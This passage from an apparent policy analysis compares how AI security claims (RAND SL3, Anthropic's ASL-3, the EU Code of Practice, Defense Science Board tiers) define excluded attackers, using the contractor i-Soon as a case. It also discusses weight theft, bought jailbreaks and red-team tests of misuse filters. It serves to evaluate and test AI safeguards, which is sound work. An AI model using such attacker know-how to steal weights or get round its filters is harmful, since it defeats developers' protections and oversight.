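- The lone user is a hacktivist with $5,000 worth of AI agents, which find an unknown flaw within a few weeks.

The table shows which of these attackers each of six security claims would cover. The last two claims use exclusions written for other purposes in insurance and nuclear regulation.

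| Security claim | Contractor | Criminal group | Cloud employee | Lone user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure up to the Defense Science Board's Tier IV | Covered | Covered | Cannot be placed | Covered |
| RAND's SL3 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, if the agents add no more than OC3 allows |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 list of May 2025 | Excluded | Covered | Cannot be placed | Covered |
| The minimum in the EU's Code of Practice | Cannot be placed | Covered | Covered | Covered, on the same condition |
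| Secure except against "state-backed" attacks | Excluded | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Secure except against "an enemy of the United States" | Cannot be placed | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The six claims differ most on the contractor. Two cover it, two exclude it, and two are unclear. The EU's minimum covers "non-state" outsiders, and a private company working for a ministry could count as either state or non-state. Applying the nuclear wording requires deciding whether the contractor's government is an enemy.

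The answer under Anthropic's list also depends on when the agency became involved. If the contractor stole the weights first and sold them afterwards, as i-Soon did with some of its data, the list would probably cover it as a criminal hacker group. The "state-backed" exclusion probably wouldn't apply, since no state had backed the theft when it happened. The answers under RAND's and the Board's schemes would stay the same. RAND classifies operations rather than organizations, so a job for eight i-Soon employees is still within OC3, even though the company at times had more than 100 employees and took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021.

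All six claims cover the criminal group, though its tier is unclear. Like the Defense Science Board's Tier I attackers, it relies on others for its code, but the code exploits an unknown flaw, which suggests Tier III. The Board noted that low-tier attackers can use very sophisticated tools that others have developed and exposed, but an exploit that is still secret doesn't quite fit that description. The group's tier doesn't affect whether a claim that reaches Tier IV covers it, but it would decide whether a claim to withstand Tiers I and II did. If the group had $5 million, it would exceed the limits in RAND's OC3 and the EU's minimum, but Anthropic's list would still cover it.

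The cloud employee may not need malicious code, and the Board has no tier for an insider who acts alone. Under Anthropic's list, the employee may be one of the excluded insiders, as in the dispute over cloud staff. If not, none of the groups in scope clearly includes a lone thief at a partner company. RAND and the EU avoid the problem by looking at the person's access.

Common Criteria is missing from the table because its points belong to attacks, not attackers.

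### The schemes on the five tests

RAND's SL3 and the EU's minimum are the easiest claims to test by imitating the attacker, because both specify ten professionals, several months and about a million dollars or euros. A developer can also hire people to play Anthropic's "organised cybercrime groups", but has to guess how many. To imitate a state, the developer first has to describe its capability by deciding how many people, how much money and what access it has.

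An outsider who checks a claim after a theft needs different evidence under each scheme. For Common Criteria, a working reconstruction of the attack is enough. RAND's levels also require at least a rough estimate of the attackers' resources. The two borrowed exclusions require attribution, and Andrew Gould, a police witness, told the UK Parliament that getting evidence even from friendly countries can take years. Analysts can also be wrong about how many attackers there are. They had treated three Chinese groups as separate operations because the groups' methods differed so much, but Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) concludes that they were probably teams within one company. Such a mistake would affect an estimate of the attackers' headcount as well as the name given to them.

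All of the schemes need maintenance because attackers' tools improve. Labels and fixed limits become outdated, and a Common Criteria rating stays current only if somebody scores the attack again.

The EU's minimum is the clearest of the schemes about insiders but one of the least clear about proxies. RAND classifies both, but it puts the technician and the contractor in the same class even though they have almost nothing in common.

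Readers can tell whom Anthropic's list excludes more easily than whom "SL3" excludes, because they have to look up "SL3". The EU's minimum is the least informative on this point because it doesn't require companies to state exclusions. RAND's definitions seem to do best overall, mainly because they can be tested and they classify the contractor, but a company that prints only the level's number loses much of that advantage.

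### The case for describing capabilities

A developer that describes attackers by capability can find out whether its claim is false before anyone steals anything. Testers could easily imitate i-Soon's phishing, for example, by following the company's written rules, which prohibited sending emails in batches and required staff to chat with a target before sending a link.

In 2018 a former i-Soon employee sent similar emails to about 63 accounts at the US Department of Commerce and its trade agency. The attack failed partly because the trade agency required a second step at login, which would have worked just as well against an unskilled attacker. A security claim that excludes "state actors" would leave out even an attack this simple. i-Soon also sold tools that could sometimes get around a second login step, so testers should try those too.

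Applying a capability description doesn't require identifying the thief. The public knows about i-Soon's customers largely because of a leak, and a developer can't count on a similar leak after a theft. The description also treats a proxy consistently, because the eight employees are as hard to stop when they work on speculation as when an agency has placed an order.

People who prefer identity labels can reply that a contractor's own means understate what it can do. Testers with $75,000 would not have a password from the police, software flaws from the Tianfu Cup, or ShadowPad, a privately shared hacking program that i-Soon very probably sold and that Recorded Future has tracked in more than thirteen Chinese groups. Readers who see the word "state" at least know that the attacker may have more resources than its fee suggests.

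This is a good objection to describing attackers by price, but most of it can be met by counting whatever a sponsor supplies as part of the attacker's resources. An exploit has a market value even if the contractor gets it free. A claim can also specify that the attacker starts without a valid login. If the police supply a password, the attack falls outside that description, as it would if a criminal had bribed someone for the password. The remaining difficulty is that the defender may never learn what the sponsor supplied.

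### The case for identity labels

Identity labels indicate an attacker's intent and patience, which a headcount omits. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, told the UK Parliament that most organisations don't need to know about the more advanced threats, but that providers of big technology the world depends on do, because those attackers will focus on them. Prosecutors allege that the contractor i-Soon repeatedly targeted one critic of the Chinese government between 2017 and 2019. A thief who only wants money can move on to an easier victim, but an agency that wants one developer's weights can hire another contractor next year. A security claim about ten people working for three months leaves open whether the defences would hold against several such attempts.

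Supporters of capability descriptions can add a number of attempts or a longer period to the claim. They can also argue that a contractor's identity is a poor guide to intent. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security firm SentinelOne, told Dark Reading that i-Soon's past targets shouldn't be taken as a sign of its future interests, because the company bids for work from many clients. The intent is the client's, and the defender often can't tell who the client is. Still, the argument from patience is strong when a developer is deciding how much protection to build, though weaker when the developer states what the finished protection can withstand.

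Governments can also use identity labels to see which attackers are their responsibility. American prosecutors could charge i-Soon's staff, which no AI developer can do, and Margin Research found that indictments can lead employees to leave such companies. A foreign ministry can't tell from "ten professionals with $1 million" that it needs to act. But a government can get the suspect's name from an incident report, so the security claim doesn't have to include it. Even with a label, it isn't always clear who should respond. According to The Record, Dowden warned that Russian groups aligned with the state but not controlled by it complicated Britain's options for responding.

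Few readers know what OC3 is. Almost all have some idea of what "state actors" means, but their ideas differ. Many would probably picture an elite intelligence service rather than poorly paid employees sending fake login pages for a police bureau. Those readers would think the exclusion much narrower than it is.

The argument that capability is hard to observe before an attack is more difficult to answer. Even with hundreds of i-Soon's internal files, BfV concluded that the company's technical level "can only be assumed". RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. A developer usually knows much more about which governments might want its weights than about what their hackers can do.

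A security claim can state what capability a system withstands without measuring any real attacker, just as engineers can build a sea wall to withstand a four-metre surge without knowing how high the next one will be. People who rely on the system also want to know how often attackers exceed that limit, and the best evidence is often a list of named groups and what they have done. This is a good reason to publish names alongside a capability limit, but it doesn't justify replacing the limit with them.

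### One exclusion written three ways

The same choice arises for misuse. In 2025 Anthropic's policy required tests showing that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. This describes attackers by capability, although the next page of the policy lists weight thieves mostly by label. Anthropic deliberately didn't specify the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark. It explained that a sensible pass mark depends partly on how well the company monitors use and how fast it can respond to jailbreaks.

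Suppose a developer claims, "Our safeguards keep people from getting substantial help from our model with breaking into computer systems, beyond what freely downloadable models offer." Here are three ways to write the exclusion, all invented, including the figures.

- **Label:** "This claim does not cover state actors."
- **Limits:** "This claim does not cover misuse that takes more than ten people experienced in defeating AI safeguards, three months, $1 million or any access beyond customer accounts. Those people may use any AI model on general sale. The $1 million includes anything a sponsor supplies, and AI tools at their market price even if stolen."
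- **Limits with examples:** The same text, followed by "Large intelligence agencies and the companies that host our model are examples of attackers who may exceed these limits. The limits decide what we exclude, and the examples do not."

The four attackers now want to use the model for hacking. The criminal group spends its $500,000 on a jailbreak, and the lone user has AI agents search for one.

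| Attacker | Label | Limits | Limits with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| Criminal group | Covered, however rich it is | Covered, up to $1 million | Covered, up to $1 million |
| Cloud employee | Covered | Excluded if the technician uses the server access | Excluded on the same condition, with the host named |
| Lone user | Covered | Covered | Covered |

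The label wrongly excludes eight contractors whom good safeguards might well stop. It also wrongly covers a technician who may be able to run the weights with no safeguards at all, so the developer is promising something that its filters can't deliver. The clause doesn't rule out running the weights directly, though the developer could object that this is theft and has nothing to do with a misuse claim. The second version rules it out by limiting access to customer accounts.

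The second and third versions cover the same attacks. The examples help readers who don't know what ten people and $1 million can achieve. They might also lead a hasty reader to think that anyone working for an intelligence agency is excluded, which is why the last sentence is there.

To support the version with the label, the developer would need evidence that its safeguards stop every non-state attacker, including very rich ones, and no test could provide that. If the developer excludes states because they would gain little from the model, it also needs a trial in which experienced hackers work with and without the model. After a serious case of misuse, someone would have to establish who the attackers worked for.

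Testing the version with limits would take a lot of work but is possible. Ten people working 40 hours a week for 13 weeks would spend 5,200 hours. Testers in Anthropic's earlier study of its filters spent more than 3,000 hours, which is of the same order, but there were far more of them. The testers would also need money to buy jailbreaks and AI tools. The developer would have to repeat the test after major model releases, and an auditor would have to check that a customer account can't reach an unfiltered version of the model. The claim would be false if the testers succeeded within the limits, but their failure would show only that one capable team had not succeeded.

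The third version needs the same test and a reason for each example, such as the host's physical control of the servers. The evidence for the examples can be weaker, because a mistaken one doesn't change what the claim covers. The developer should still be careful about naming small companies. Margin Research found that some hacking groups use public accusations as marketing, and a leading AI developer's statement that it can't keep such a group out would be excellent advertising.
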